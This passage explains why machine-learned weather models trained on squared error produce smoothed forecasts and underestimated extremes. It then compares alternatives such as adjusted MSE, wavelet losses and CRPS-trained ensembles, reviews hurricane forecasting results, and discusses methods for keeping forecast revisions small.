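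If a forecast wave has the right amplitude A but is shifted by an angle φ, where 360° is a whole wavelength, its MSE is A²(1 − cos φ). Leaving the wave out gives an MSE of A²/2, which is lower once cos φ falls below ½, at a shift of more than 60°, or one-sixth of a wavelength. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but puts the crossover at about half a wavelength. At that shift, the misplaced wave's MSE is already four times that of leaving the wave out.

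A model can also forecast the wave with a smaller amplitude. If the forecast has a fraction a of the true amplitude A, the mean squared error is A²(1 + a² − 2a cos φ)/2, which is smallest at a = cos φ. The correlation between two waves that differ in phase by φ is also cos φ, so the best amplitude again follows the rule σ = ρ.

### Why small features disappear first

If a forecast misplaces a feature with a 300 km wavelength by 50 km, the shift is one-sixth of a wavelength, or 60° of phase, and the squared error is as large as if the forecast had left the feature out. For a planetary wave 6,000 km long, the same displacement is a shift of 3°, and the squared error relative to the wave's squared amplitude is more than 300 times smaller.

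The *power spectrum* of a weather map shows how much of its variability belongs to each spatial scale. Meteorologists calculate it by writing the map as a sum of wave patterns on the sphere. Each pattern has a *wavenumber*, and dividing 40,000 km by it gives the approximate wavelength. The squared error of the whole map is the sum of the squared errors at all wavenumbers. If P is the forecast's power at one wavenumber, Q the real power and C the *coherence*, which is the correlation between forecast and reality at that scale, the error there is

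P + Q − 2C√(PQ).

At each scale, squared error is smallest when √(P/Q), the ratio of forecast amplitude to real amplitude, equals the coherence C. The best-scoring forecast therefore reproduces nearly all of the real amplitude at scales where coherence is near 1 and almost none where it is near 0.

Coherence falls first at small scales because the atmosphere is chaotic. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* how errors in such systems grow fastest at the smallest scales, reach their maximum there, and then spread to larger ones. A thunderstorm becomes unpredictable within hours, while the large waves that steer weather systems stay predictable for many days. As the lead time grows, the forecast with the lowest squared error has to smooth larger and larger features.

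The amount of smoothing also depends on the training procedure. Developers often train a network on single steps first, then on chains of steps. Training only on six-hour steps favours smoothing only what the network cannot predict six hours ahead, while training on three-day chains favours much more smoothing. *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026) finds that an ideal, perfectly trained model approximately follows the mean of the possible forecasts over the range of lead times in its loss function.

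### Smoothing in working models

Subich and colleagues tracked a version of GraphCast through training, measuring its coherence and how much of the real amplitude it reproduced for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, at a wavelength of about 400 km. After a quick adjustment from random output, the two measures moved almost together. The network first flattened features of this size, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to chained forecasts of up to three days, the smoothing at longer lead times increased.

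The finished model produces forecasts on a grid with points about 28 km apart. Five days ahead, its forecasts had lost a quarter of the real power at a wavelength of about 1,250 km. The 25% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it shows that a forecast can lack detail at scales much larger than its grid spacing. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, the five-day forecast put the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. Winds spread over thousands of kilometres steer a hurricane, so smoothing hardly affects its track, but it weakens the hurricane itself, which is much smaller. Briefly retraining the model with a different loss function later removed most of the smoothing, which is strong evidence that the original loss function caused it.

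Garg and colleagues compared ten learned models with several network designs. They started each model from ERA5 on up to 30 dates covering all four seasons and compared the results with ERA5. They class seven of the models as trained on squared error. Two others were trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for a forecast distribution over a single number. The tenth, Atlas, is a diffusion model, which generates random samples of possible weather.

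In one-day forecasts, all ten models had close to the right power at most scales. By day 5, seven of them had less than half the real power in pressure patterns about 5.5 km up at wavelengths of around 500 km, and by day 15 the same was true at around 1,300 km. The other three kept their fine-scale power, and Atlas had too much.

The team also scored each model's wind spectrum on an index where 1 is perfect. At day 5, the seven scored between 0.34 and 0.80, and the other three between 0.94 and 0.98. The most informative comparison is between ECMWF's AIFS and AIFS-ENS, which the study lists as having the same network type and size, data and training strategy. AIFS was trained on squared error and scored 0.59, which means its power was typically wrong by a factor of about 6.5. AIFS-ENS was trained on a version of the CRPS and scored 0.95, which means its power was typically wrong by a factor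 of about 1.3.

Most of the models differ in several ways at once, so this is not a controlled experiment. The classification is also imperfect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe Pangu-Weather, one of the seven, as trained on absolute error. That loss favours the median, which can remove an uncertain storm altogether. In the example with four towns, the median is no storm in any town.

Satellite forecasts show the same pattern within hours. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space*, Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on squared error to predict infrared images of clouds over about a fifth of the Earth's surface, at ten-minute intervals. One of the two versions they tested in June and July 2025 also received large-scale weather data. Its one-hour forecasts had about as much detail as a physics-based model's at scales above 20 km.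 By three hours, its forecasts had lost substantial spectral power at scales below 100 km, while features above 1,000 km were intact. The physics-based model's spectrum barely changed with lead time.

The simpler version smoothed more and produced spurious wave-like clouds about 50 km across, which grew between the first hour and the third. Training on chains of steps would have reduced this noise, but the team decided against it because it would also have increased the smoothing. A spectrum measures how much detail there is at each scale, not whether the detail is in the right place, so a spectrum alone would not reveal the noise if it exactly replaced the missing power.

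Squared error explains only some of the unrealistic behaviour of learned weather models. In physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow very quickly (the "butterfly effect"), but in learned models they usually do not. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss on a simplified atmosphere with 8 large-scale and 256 small-scale variables. Networks trained on only the large-scale variables at long intervals lacked the rapid growth. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals came close to reproducing it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The team therefore attributes the missing butterfly effect mainly to coarse training data.

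### Underestimated extremes

Smoothing should cause the largest errors in extreme weather. Garg and colleagues examined two heatwaves and two cold outbreaks, at places where the temperature was more than two standard deviations from normal. The models underestimated the extremes, and the error grew roughly in proportion to the extremity. At day 5, each additional standard deviation of heat increased the underestimate by as much as 0.28 standard deviations. For cold, this slope was between 0.34 and 0.56. AIFS had almost no such bias in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, but its slope was about 0.44 in both cold outbreaks. FourCastNet 3 had the steepest slope in the 2021 Texas freeze even though it was trained on the CRPS, so squared error cannot be the only cause.

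The team attributes the pattern to a limit on how far learned models can extrapolate beyond their training data. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfect forecast of the mean would produce the same pattern. Selecting the days that turned out extreme keeps the high outcomes and discards the low ones that were equally consistent with the forecast.

In the earlier example, suppose forecast and outcome are jointly normal with correlation ρ = 0.6. On days when the outcome is 3 standard deviations above normal, the lowest-error forecast averages ρ² × 3 = 1.08, and the shortfall grows by 0.64 for each further standard deviation. Yet this forecast has no bias that a user could correct in advance, because whenever it is 1.08, the outcome also averages 1.08. The forecast with realistic variance averages 1.8 on the same extreme days, which looks much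 better, but it exaggerates, because whenever it is 1.8, the outcome averages only 1.08. For an ideal mean forecast, the shortfall's slope would be 0.28 at a correlation of 0.85 and 0.56 at a correlation of 0.66. The slopes in the ten-model study are therefore not enough on their own to establish that the models fail to extrapolate.

Counting how often a model forecasts a record avoids this problem, because the count does not depend on what happened afterwards. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted the places and times over land in 2020 where forecast winds exceeded the local monthly record. ERA5 contained 2,676 such cases. ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, HRES, had 4,438 two days ahead and 4,681 ten days ahead. The learned model FuXi had 1,096 two days ahead and 38 ten days ahead. The effect varies between models, and Pangu-Weather's count rose slightly, from 1,344 two days ahead to 1,452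 ten days ahead.

For temperature, the ranking of models on record-breaking events depended on which data set was treated as the truth. Two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error on heat records was 1.42 K against ERA5, compared with 2.27 K for HRES. Against ECMWF's operational data, the errors on the same events were 1.40 K for GraphCast and 0.87 K for HRES. For wind records, HRES had the smaller error against both data sets.

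### When a smooth forecast is the right answer

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that muted extremes do not show that a model trained on squared error is deficient, because such a model estimates the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, and it can overshoot or miss an extreme. Comparing the two on record-breaking days confuses the type of forecast with its quality. On the heat records they studied, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, which gave it a much lower error on those days. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation rather than to superior skill.

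Other evidence also suggests that smooth forecasts can hold good information. Biegert and colleagues, cited by Van Velthoven and colleagues, applied the same statistical recalibration to learned forecasts and HRES, and found that the learned forecasts often contained more information about extremes. Learned ensembles, which represent a range of outcomes, also beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in both 2026 studies, so learning from data does not in itself prevent a system from forecasting records.

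Whether the mean is useful depends on the decision. If heating demand rises in proportion to the cold, an energy company can estimate its expected demand from the mean temperature. But the power in wind grows with the cube of its speed. If the speed is equally likely to be 5 or 15 metres per second, the mean is 10, and 10³ is 1,000. The average of 5³ and 15³ is 1,750, so using the mean speed understates the expected power by 43%.

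The mean is also unsuitable for anyone who needs a possible state of the atmosphere, for example to feed into another model or to study a storm's structure, because the average of many possible weather maps is usually not itself a possible map. The defence is therefore sound for users who want a mean and know they have one, but a smooth map is still not a realistic picture of tomorrow's weather.

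### How blurring can look like skill

By the same formula, smoothing can mislead a comparison between forecasts. Suppose one forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with the weather and realistic variance, so its MSE is 0.80. A second has a correlation of only 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.5, the best choice for that correlation, so its MSE is 0.75. The second forecast has the lower MSE although it tracks the weather less well. Multiplying the first forecast by 0.6 would reduce its MSE to 0.64 and reverse the ranking without adding any information.

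Comparing a learned model with a physics-based one on squared error can favour the learned model because its forecasts are smoother. Training has adjusted its amplitude to the score, while the physics-based model keeps the variance that its equations produce. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues report in a conference abstract, *On the effective resolution of AI*, that lower effective resolution improves mean-square scores, especially at longer lead times. They propose rescaling the spectra before comparing two models, to estimate how much of an apparent advantage comes only from smoothing. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers made a similar check by repeating their comparison with optimal blurring, and found that smoothness did not fully explain the model's advantage. Evaluating both models on a coarser grid may not correct for smoothing, because smoothing also affects fairly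 large scales.

In the ten-model comparison, FengWu, a learned model trained on squared error, was among the three best models at most lead times on root mean squared error (the square root of MSE) for pressure patterns. But it had the worst wind spectrum of the ten. By day 5, its winds had less than half the real power at wavelengths below roughly 2,700 km. A buyer who saw only the error score would not know how much detail was missing, though the comparison does not show that smoothing caused FengWu's high rank.

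*FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, notes that a model's root mean squared error can get worse once training no longer rewards it for blurring. Developers who accept only changes that lower this error may therefore reject one that makes forecasts more realistic.

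## Loss functions that keep forecasts realistic

Developers have found two main ways to stop rewarding smoothness. One is to keep a single forecast but score the strength of its features separately from their position. The other is to train a model to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment, and score the whole set. Both approaches restore much of the missing detail, but they replace squared error with new proxies that are also imperfect.

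### Scoring amplitude and position separately

At one spatial scale, let P be the forecast's power, Q the real power and C the coherence between forecast and reality. The squared error at that scale, P + Q − 2C√(PQ), is the same as

(√P − √Q)² + 2√(PQ)(1 − C).

The amplitude term, (√P − √Q)², is zero when features have the right strength. The rest is a position term, which is zero when they are in the right places. The factor √(PQ) shrinks as the forecast gets weaker, so a model can reduce its penalty for misplaced features by flattening them. Subich and colleagues replace √(PQ) with the larger of the two powers. Their *adjusted mean squared error* (AMSE) is the sum over all scales of

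(√P − √Q)² + 2 max(P, Q)(1 − C).

If the forecast is weaker than reality, max(P, Q) equals Q, so the position term no longer depends on the forecast's amplitude, and flattening the forecast further only increases the amplitude term. If the forecast is stronger than reality, both terms grow with P. For any fixed coherence, the real amplitude therefore gives the lowest score. With a coherence of 0.6 and a real amplitude of 1, the two losses compare as follows.

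| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

AMSE is zero only for a perfect forecast, and it has no settings to tune. It has to score each scale separately, because a model scored on the whole map at once could compensate for missing fine detail by exaggerating large features. It also favours full amplitude at scales where the coherence is zero, so the forecast contains small features of realistic strength in more or less random places. These will mislead anyone who reads them as predictions.

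To test the loss, the team retrained the published GraphCast model, first on single six-hour steps and then on chains of up to three days. This took about 26 GPU-days, whereas training similar models from scratch takes about a GPU-year. The forecasts' effective resolution, the smallest scale at which they behave realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

Those two figures are defined differently. The 1,250 km figure is the original model's 25% cutoff for lost power. The retrained model smooths slightly at moderate scales but recovers at finer ones, so the team used a different limit for it. In long forecasts it has too much power at wavelengths below about 160 km, so noise has replaced blur at the finest scales. A version that stopped after single-step retraining was noisier, with a limit of 450 km, and had less skill at every scale in long forecasts.

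Extra training alone does not explain the sharper forecasts. When the team repeated the same schedule with ordinary squared error and with absolute error, both models still smoothed fine detail too much. Extra training does explain much of the improvement in the CRPS, where lower is better. The team used it to score a makeshift ensemble of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart. For pressure patterns about 5.5 km up, 7.5 days ahead, the original model scored 162.5, the model retrained on squared error scored 155.7, and the model retrained on AMSE scored 153.3. The model retrained on absolute error did best on the humidity and wind measures that the team tabulated.

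The clearest practical gain was in forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones. For storms between June and September 2022, the original GraphCast predicted winds that were too weak, and the bias grew with lead time. The retrained model kept storms about as strong as in the weather analyses it starts from, although storms in those analyses are weaker than observed. Errors in the storms' positions did not change. Rainfall forecasts got worse on the CRPS at short lead times. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being localised and never negative, so that a sum of waves describes it poorly.

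### What realism costs in pointwise error

A forecast with realistic amplitude has a squared error 2/(1 + C) times the lowest possible at the same coherence, C. The ratio is 1.25 at a coherence of 0.6 but only 1.01 at 0.98. Most of the variability in pressure, for example, belongs to large, predictable features, so restoring the small ones can increase the total error only modestly. Dunstan and colleagues retrained FastNet, a global model with a grid spacing of about 110 km, on a version of AMSE that gives small scales extra weight. The retrained model's root mean squared error was only a few percent higher than that of the version trained on squared error. Its forecasts of Hurricane Ian had stronger winds and a clearer structure, although the central pressure was still too high, probably because of the coarse grid.

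Even with the new loss, FastNet's forecasts still had spurious power at scales near 2°, the approximate spacing of the mesh points it uses for internal calculations. This spurious power grew with lead time and partly offset the power lost to smoothing, so the model's score for spectral accuracy sometimes improved as its forecasts got longer.

Dunstan and colleagues suppressed the mesh pattern by also scoring horizontal gradients, or how quickly each quantity changes from place to place. In forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023, this removed a honeycomb pattern from winds calculated from the pressure field. But it raised the root mean squared error, and at long lead times the model put the storm too far west.

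Dunstan and colleagues made a third change to correct forecast winds that were too slow. Weather models usually split wind into eastward and northward components. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow towards the east or the north. The average of the two has components of 5 and 5, which is a wind of only 7.1 metres per second towards the north-east. Squared error on the components therefore favours a wind that is too slow whenever the direction is uncertain. FastNet's modified loss scores speed separately from direction and gives speed five times the weight. This reduced the slow bias, but direction got worse in strong winds, and the very strongest winds were still too weak. They report that a model with all three changes has very similar squared error to one trained on squared error alone.

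Forecasts on kilometre-scale grids need more precise control over location. The waves in AMSE extend across the whole map, so the loss does not tie an error closely to one place. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *wavelets*, short wave-like patterns confined to a small area. Its loss splits each map into wavelets of different sizes and six orientations, applies the amplitude and position terms of AMSE to each group, and scores the large-scale remainder by squared error.

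Three versions of a model that forecasts the UK's weather on a 1.5 km grid were trained with different loss functions: squared error, a form of AMSE and the wavelet loss. All three were tested on all of 2023. In forecasts one day ahead, the version trained on squared error lacked fine detail in wind and rain. AMSE restored some of that detail, and the wavelet loss brought the spectra closest to those of the Met Office's analyses.

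The versions' ranking against weather station observations depended on the metric. The version trained on squared error generally had a slightly lower root mean squared error, especially for rain. The wavelet version generally did better, most clearly for wind, on a neighbourhood score, which treats the grid points around a station as an ensemble and so tolerates small position errors. Chappell and colleagues caution that more realistic intensity could also improve the neighbourhood score, so a better score does not prove that the extra features were nearly in the right place. All three versions still underestimated the heaviest rain.

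### Training an ensemble on the CRPS

A single sharp forecast has to commit itself to one position for each storm. An ensemble can show several. Suppose a model produces M forecasts x₁ to x_M of one quantity, such as the wind in one town, and the outcome is y. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, give the version of the CRPS that statisticians call *fair*:

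(1/M) Σ |xₘ − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ |xₘ − xₗ|,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different members. The accuracy term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The spread term, which the formula subtracts, is half the average distance between one member and another. With two members the score is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

In the earlier example of a storm that hits one of two towns, each town has an equal chance of getting 0 or 10 units of extra wind.

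| Two-member ensemble for one town | Accuracy term | Spread term | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members forecast 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both members forecast 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each member independently forecasts 0 or 10 at random | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Each member independently forecasts −5 or 15 at random | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Every forecast between 0 and 10 is on average 5 units from the outcome, so blurring does not improve the accuracy term, and it loses the benefit of the spread term. Under squared error, by contrast, the blurred forecast has half the expected error of the random one. The members do not keep spreading apart because, once they go beyond the possible outcomes, the accuracy term grows faster than the spread term, as the last row of the table shows.

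The score is also lowest on average when the forecast probabilities are right. If the storm hits the town with probability p and each member forecasts a hit with probability q, the expected score is 10[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]. This is ten times the expected Brier score, and its minimum is at q = p.

The network receives random numbers along with the current weather so that it can produce different ensemble members. Training on squared error would favour ignoring the random numbers, because any variation around the mean increases the error. With the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the network scores better if it uses them to produce different possible outcomes.

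Under the fair formula, if one member of a two-member ensemble equals the outcome exactly, the score is zero whatever the other member forecasts. Lang and colleagues prevent this by mixing in 5% of the standard CRPS, which has 2M² in place of 2M(M − 1) and so penalises the other member's error.

### When every point scores well but the map is wrong

The CRPS scores one number at a time, while a global map with a quarter-degree grid has about a million points. In the example, suppose that every member of one ensemble puts the storm in exactly one of the two towns. A second ensemble draws the weather in each town separately, so a quarter of its members have two storms and another quarter have none, both of which are impossible. Each town still has a storm in half the members of either ensemble, so the CRPS in each town is 2.5 for both. Scoring the difference in wind between the towns distinguishes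 them, with an expected CRPS of 5 for the realistic ensemble and 6.25 for the other.

Lang and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using versions of ECMWF's ensemble model with a grid spacing of about 1°. They first compared three training losses: the CRPS at each point; the *energy score*, which extends the CRPS by treating the whole map as a single vector; and a loss consisting mainly of a local energy score for each point and its neighbours. Overall skill was similar, but in the tropics the model trained with the local score did somewhat better and the one trained with the global score somewhat worse.

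The differences were larger in the spectra. The team trained smaller models with twelve losses and compared how the forecast fields changed with lead time at each scale. The CRPS at each point and the global energy score left small-scale variability poorly constrained, and every loss that accounted for scale constrained it better. Some of these losses smoothed each map over distances of roughly 100 to 800 km and scored each level of detail separately. Others scored the wave patterns in the map or the differences between neighbouring points.

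The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method. Adding a score for wave patterns helped less than splitting the map into layers, but once the team also weighted the scales, the two methods' spectra looked very similar. The team estimated the weights roughly from the data, and some losses overcorrected, leaving slightly too little small-scale variability early in the forecast.

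The poor result for the global energy score is the most informative because that score is strictly proper for the whole map. A model that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the relationships between all the points. But propriety only determines where the minimum lies, not how quickly the score worsens away from it. Earlier studies cited by Lang and colleagues found that the energy score responds weakly to errors in the correlations between points, especially when there are many points. A model can therefore get close to the best score while its fine detail is still wrong. A CRPS calculated point by point is an even weaker proxy for realism, since a perfect score at every point does not guarantee a realistic map.

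These models were small and trained on a short schedule, and larger ones might do better even without a scale-aware loss. Working models also have other safeguards. ECMWF's operational ensemble now uses a loss that scores forecasts at several scales. FourCastNet 3 has a spectral term in its loss and takes as input random numbers that vary smoothly across the map. These additions, as well as the CRPS, may therefore contribute to the realistic spectra of the CRPS-trained models in the ten-model comparison.

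### The hurricane record

Google DeepMind's ensemble models use a design called a Functional Generative Network (FGN). According to Lang and colleagues, FGN is trained on the CRPS and applies the same random numbers at every location, which encourages a coherent map. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Its spread also matched its typical error well at all lead times.

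The company's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is an FGN with additional training data. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the team trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and expert-checked records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The accompanying paper appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were on average at least as good as other leading models' forecasts with a lead time one day shorter. Its three-day forecasts were typically off by around 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed.

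It is hard to say how much the loss function contributed, because WeatherNext Cyclones also learned intensity directly from storm records. Global weather analyses show cyclones as weaker than they were, and no loss function can correct that bias in a model trained only on those analyses. WeatherNext Cyclones differs from earlier models in its design, loss and labels, and nobody has yet published a comparison that separates their effects.

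WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's single-forecast model, AIFS, was excellent at predicting hurricanes' tracks in the 2025 season but had no skill at predicting their intensity. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes this weakness to both the model's deterministic training and its grid, which at about 0.25° is too coarse to resolve a cyclone's core. But WeatherNext Cyclones has nearly the same grid spacing, 28 km, so a coarse grid alone does not prevent good intensity forecasts. Google DeepMind says it does not yet fully understand why its model works so well at this resolution.

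The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI-based models in its real-time operations in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the centre's official review of that season, compares the official forecasts with those of the models available to its forecasters. In the Atlantic, the mean of DeepMind's ensemble was the only model in the comparison that outperformed the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, though only slightly. The comparison excludes the season's first two storms, for which the DeepMind forecasts were not available. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's mean excelled from 48 to 120 hours.

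Forecasters can use an ensemble mean here without bringing the blurring back if they average the peak wind of each member's storm instead of averaging the maps. If half the members put a storm with 10 extra units of wind in one town and half put it in the other, the average of the peaks is 10, but the averaged map has a peak of only 5.

The evidence on intensity for 2025 is good but less settled. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports a preliminary analysis by James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the centre, that ranked DeepMind's model first for track and intensity in both ocean basins. The official review singles out the model's track forecasts, and finds that the centre's human forecasters predicted rapid intensification better than the models. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping those forecasters predict the rapid intensification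 of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica that October.

In 2026 the company increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 to capture rare outcomes of this kind. By early September the model was ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). In October it correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). On intensity, DeepMind's model only kept pace with the official forecasts up to September 6, and the best results came from HCCA, which combines several models according to their past performance and corrects for their biases (WPLG Local 10, 2026, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*).

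## Rewarding forecasts that change little between updates

Forecasters usually predict the same date more than once. A retailer might forecast June's demand in January and again every month until June. A *forecast revision* is the change in the forecast for a fixed date when newer data arrive. Newer data improve forecasts on average, but revisions can disrupt existing plans. Some developers therefore train models to keep revisions small, which smooths forecasts over time much as training on squared error smooths weather maps over space.

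### Why planners want small revisions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner who orders June's stock months ahead. The forecast for June is 10,000 units when made in January, 14,000 in February and 9,500 in March. If the planner places a large order in February, it may be too late to cancel it in March. Large revisions can also make people distrust a forecasting system and adjust its forecasts by hand, which often makes them less accurate. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist William Nordhaus on a forecaster who kept revisions small, believing that customers could not stand a "more accurate but jumpy forecast".

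They also simulated a shop that orders a perishable product three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at a rising cost. The shop used either a stable or an unstable forecaster, and both had average forecasts that missed mean demand by 4 units, then 2, then 1. The stable forecaster's misses stayed on the same side, so its revisions were 2 units and then 1, while the unstable one's alternated between too high and too low, so its revisions were 6 and then 3. Their CRPS was almost identical at every update. With a low profit margin, the shop earned 64.96 per period with the stable forecaster and 63.61 with the unstable one. If it waited for the last forecast before ordering, it earned 52.26 with either.

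The simplest measure of stability is the average size of the revisions, usually divided by how much the series tends to change. For probability forecasts, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles of the old and new forecasts. The Flip-Flop Index measures reversals instead. It is the total size of the revisions minus the range the forecasts covered, averaged over the sequence. The June forecasts moved by 8,500 units in total over a range of 4,500, which leaves 4,000 before averaging. A steady rise from 10,000 to 12,000 to 14,000 would leave zero.

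Developers can calculate these measures without waiting for the outcome, so stability is a convenient proxy for the cost of changing plans. But a model that always forecasts the same number is perfectly stable, as Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements in Forecast Stability*.

### When keeping part of the old forecast helps

Suppose the ideal new forecast has an error variance of 1, and the ideal revision from the old forecast has a variance of 3. A planner publishes a blend, with weight w on the old forecast and 1 − w on the new one. If the new forecast is ideal, the blend leaves out a fraction w of a justified revision, and its error variance is

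1 + 3w².

Any weight on the old forecast therefore makes the blend less accurate. But suppose the new forecast also carries random noise of variance 2, perhaps because the model overreacts to last week's sales. The blend keeps a fraction 1 − w of that noise, so its error variance is

1 + 3w² + 2(1 − w)².

| Weight on old forecast, w | Error variance, ideal new forecast | Error variance, noisy new forecast | Revision variance, noisy new forecast |
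|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 2.40 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.48 | 2.20 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.08 | 2.40 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

With noise, blending improves both accuracy and stability up to w = 0.4. The best weight is the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the ideal revision variance, here 2/(2 + 3). At w = 0.8, the error is the same as the original forecast's, and the revision variance is 96% lower. A developer who compared this blend only with the original forecast would think that the added stability had not reduced accuracy, although a weight of 0.4 would have given a much lower error.

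The example assumes the old forecast has no noise. If it had independent noise of the same variance, the best weight would be about 0.29.

### Penalising revisions during training

Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke (2023), in *Improving forecast stability using deep learning*, added a penalty for revisions to N-BEATS, a neural network for forecasting time series. During training, the network forecasts the same dates from two starting points one period apart, and its loss is

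(1 − λ) × forecast error + λ × revision size.

Suppose the old forecast g is fixed, both terms of the loss are squared differences, and the mean of the possible outcomes is m. The new forecast that minimises the expected loss is then (1 − λ)m + λg, so λ plays the same role as w in the example. The real network produces both forecasts, so training can change the old one too.

On data from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, the penalty made forecasts more stable without reducing their accuracy, and sometimes improved it. Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke suggest that the penalty acts as regularisation, making the network less likely to fit noise.

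Caljon and colleagues tested whether changing λ during training works better than fixing it. If λ is high from the start, the network can get stuck producing nearly constant forecasts before it has learned to predict anything. One of their methods, task-aware random weighting, draws a new λ at each training step from a range with an upper limit. Another, uncertainty weighting, adjusts λ according to the estimated noise in each part of the loss. They used 1,428 monthly series from M3 and 48,000 from M4, with forecasts up to six months ahead. The table shows changes relative to N-BEATS without a penalty.

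| Penalty | M3 error | M3 revisions | M4 error | M4 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | +0.1% | −3% | −0.8% | −3% |
| Fixed, high | 0.0% | −10% | +0.6% | −35% |
| Random, higher limit | −0.6% | −11% | −0.7% | −17% |
| Uncertainty weighting | +7.7% | −63% | +20.5% | −74% |

Small penalties reduced accuracy little or not at all, but uncertainty weighting made forecasts more stable but much less accurate. The gains in accuracy are small compared with the differences between models. ARIMA, a standard statistical model, had 4% lower error on M3 than the unpenalised network, although its revisions were larger.

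### Averaging the old and new forecasts

A company may not be able to retrain its model, or its staff may adjust forecasts by hand before publishing them. *On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) therefore blends finished forecasts, giving the old forecast a weight w, as in the example. In the paper's "full" version, the old forecast is the one already published, which is itself a blend of earlier forecasts, so with w = 1 the first forecast for each date never changes.

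They tested five models on the monthly M3 and M4 series, on 1,000 daily series from the grocery chain Favorita, and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from the M5 competition. These are some of the results for the full version.

| Data | Model | w | Change in error | Change in revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | Pooled regression | 0.8 | −1.3% | −75% |
| M5 | LightGBM | 0.6 | −0.3% | −55% |
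| Favorita | ARIMA | 0.4 | −0.3% | −39% |
| M3 | N-BEATS | 0.2 | −0.2% | −19% |
| M4 | Exponential smoothing | 0.4 | +1.1% | −28% |
| M4 | Pooled regression | 0.6 | +4.8% | −47% |

Much of the difference between M4 and M5 seems to come from how much new data improves the forecasts. Never revising a forecast raised the error by 15–20% on M4, depending on the model, but by only 2–3% on M5. The comparison is rough because the error measure is absolute for M4 and squared for M5. Many M4 series have strong trends and seasonal patterns, which a model can follow better with another month of data, whereas another day of sales for a slow-selling product does little to improve a forecast of next week's sales.

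The benefit of blending also depends on how noisy the model is. On M5, blending most helped pooled regression, which was the least accurate model before blending. Exponential smoothing, the most accurate, gained only about 0.1%. Even without blending, it was more accurate than the best blended version of pooled regression, and its revisions were slightly smaller than those of pooled regression at w = 0.6. A retailer with a noisy model may therefore benefit more from replacing the model than from smoothing its forecasts.

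### Stabilising probability forecasts

A forecast distribution can change its width or shape while its mean stays the same, so stabilising the mean is not always enough. The *accuracy and coherence score* of Ma and colleagues is the sum of the energy score, which measures accuracy over all the forecast dates together, and λ times a distance between successive forecast distributions.

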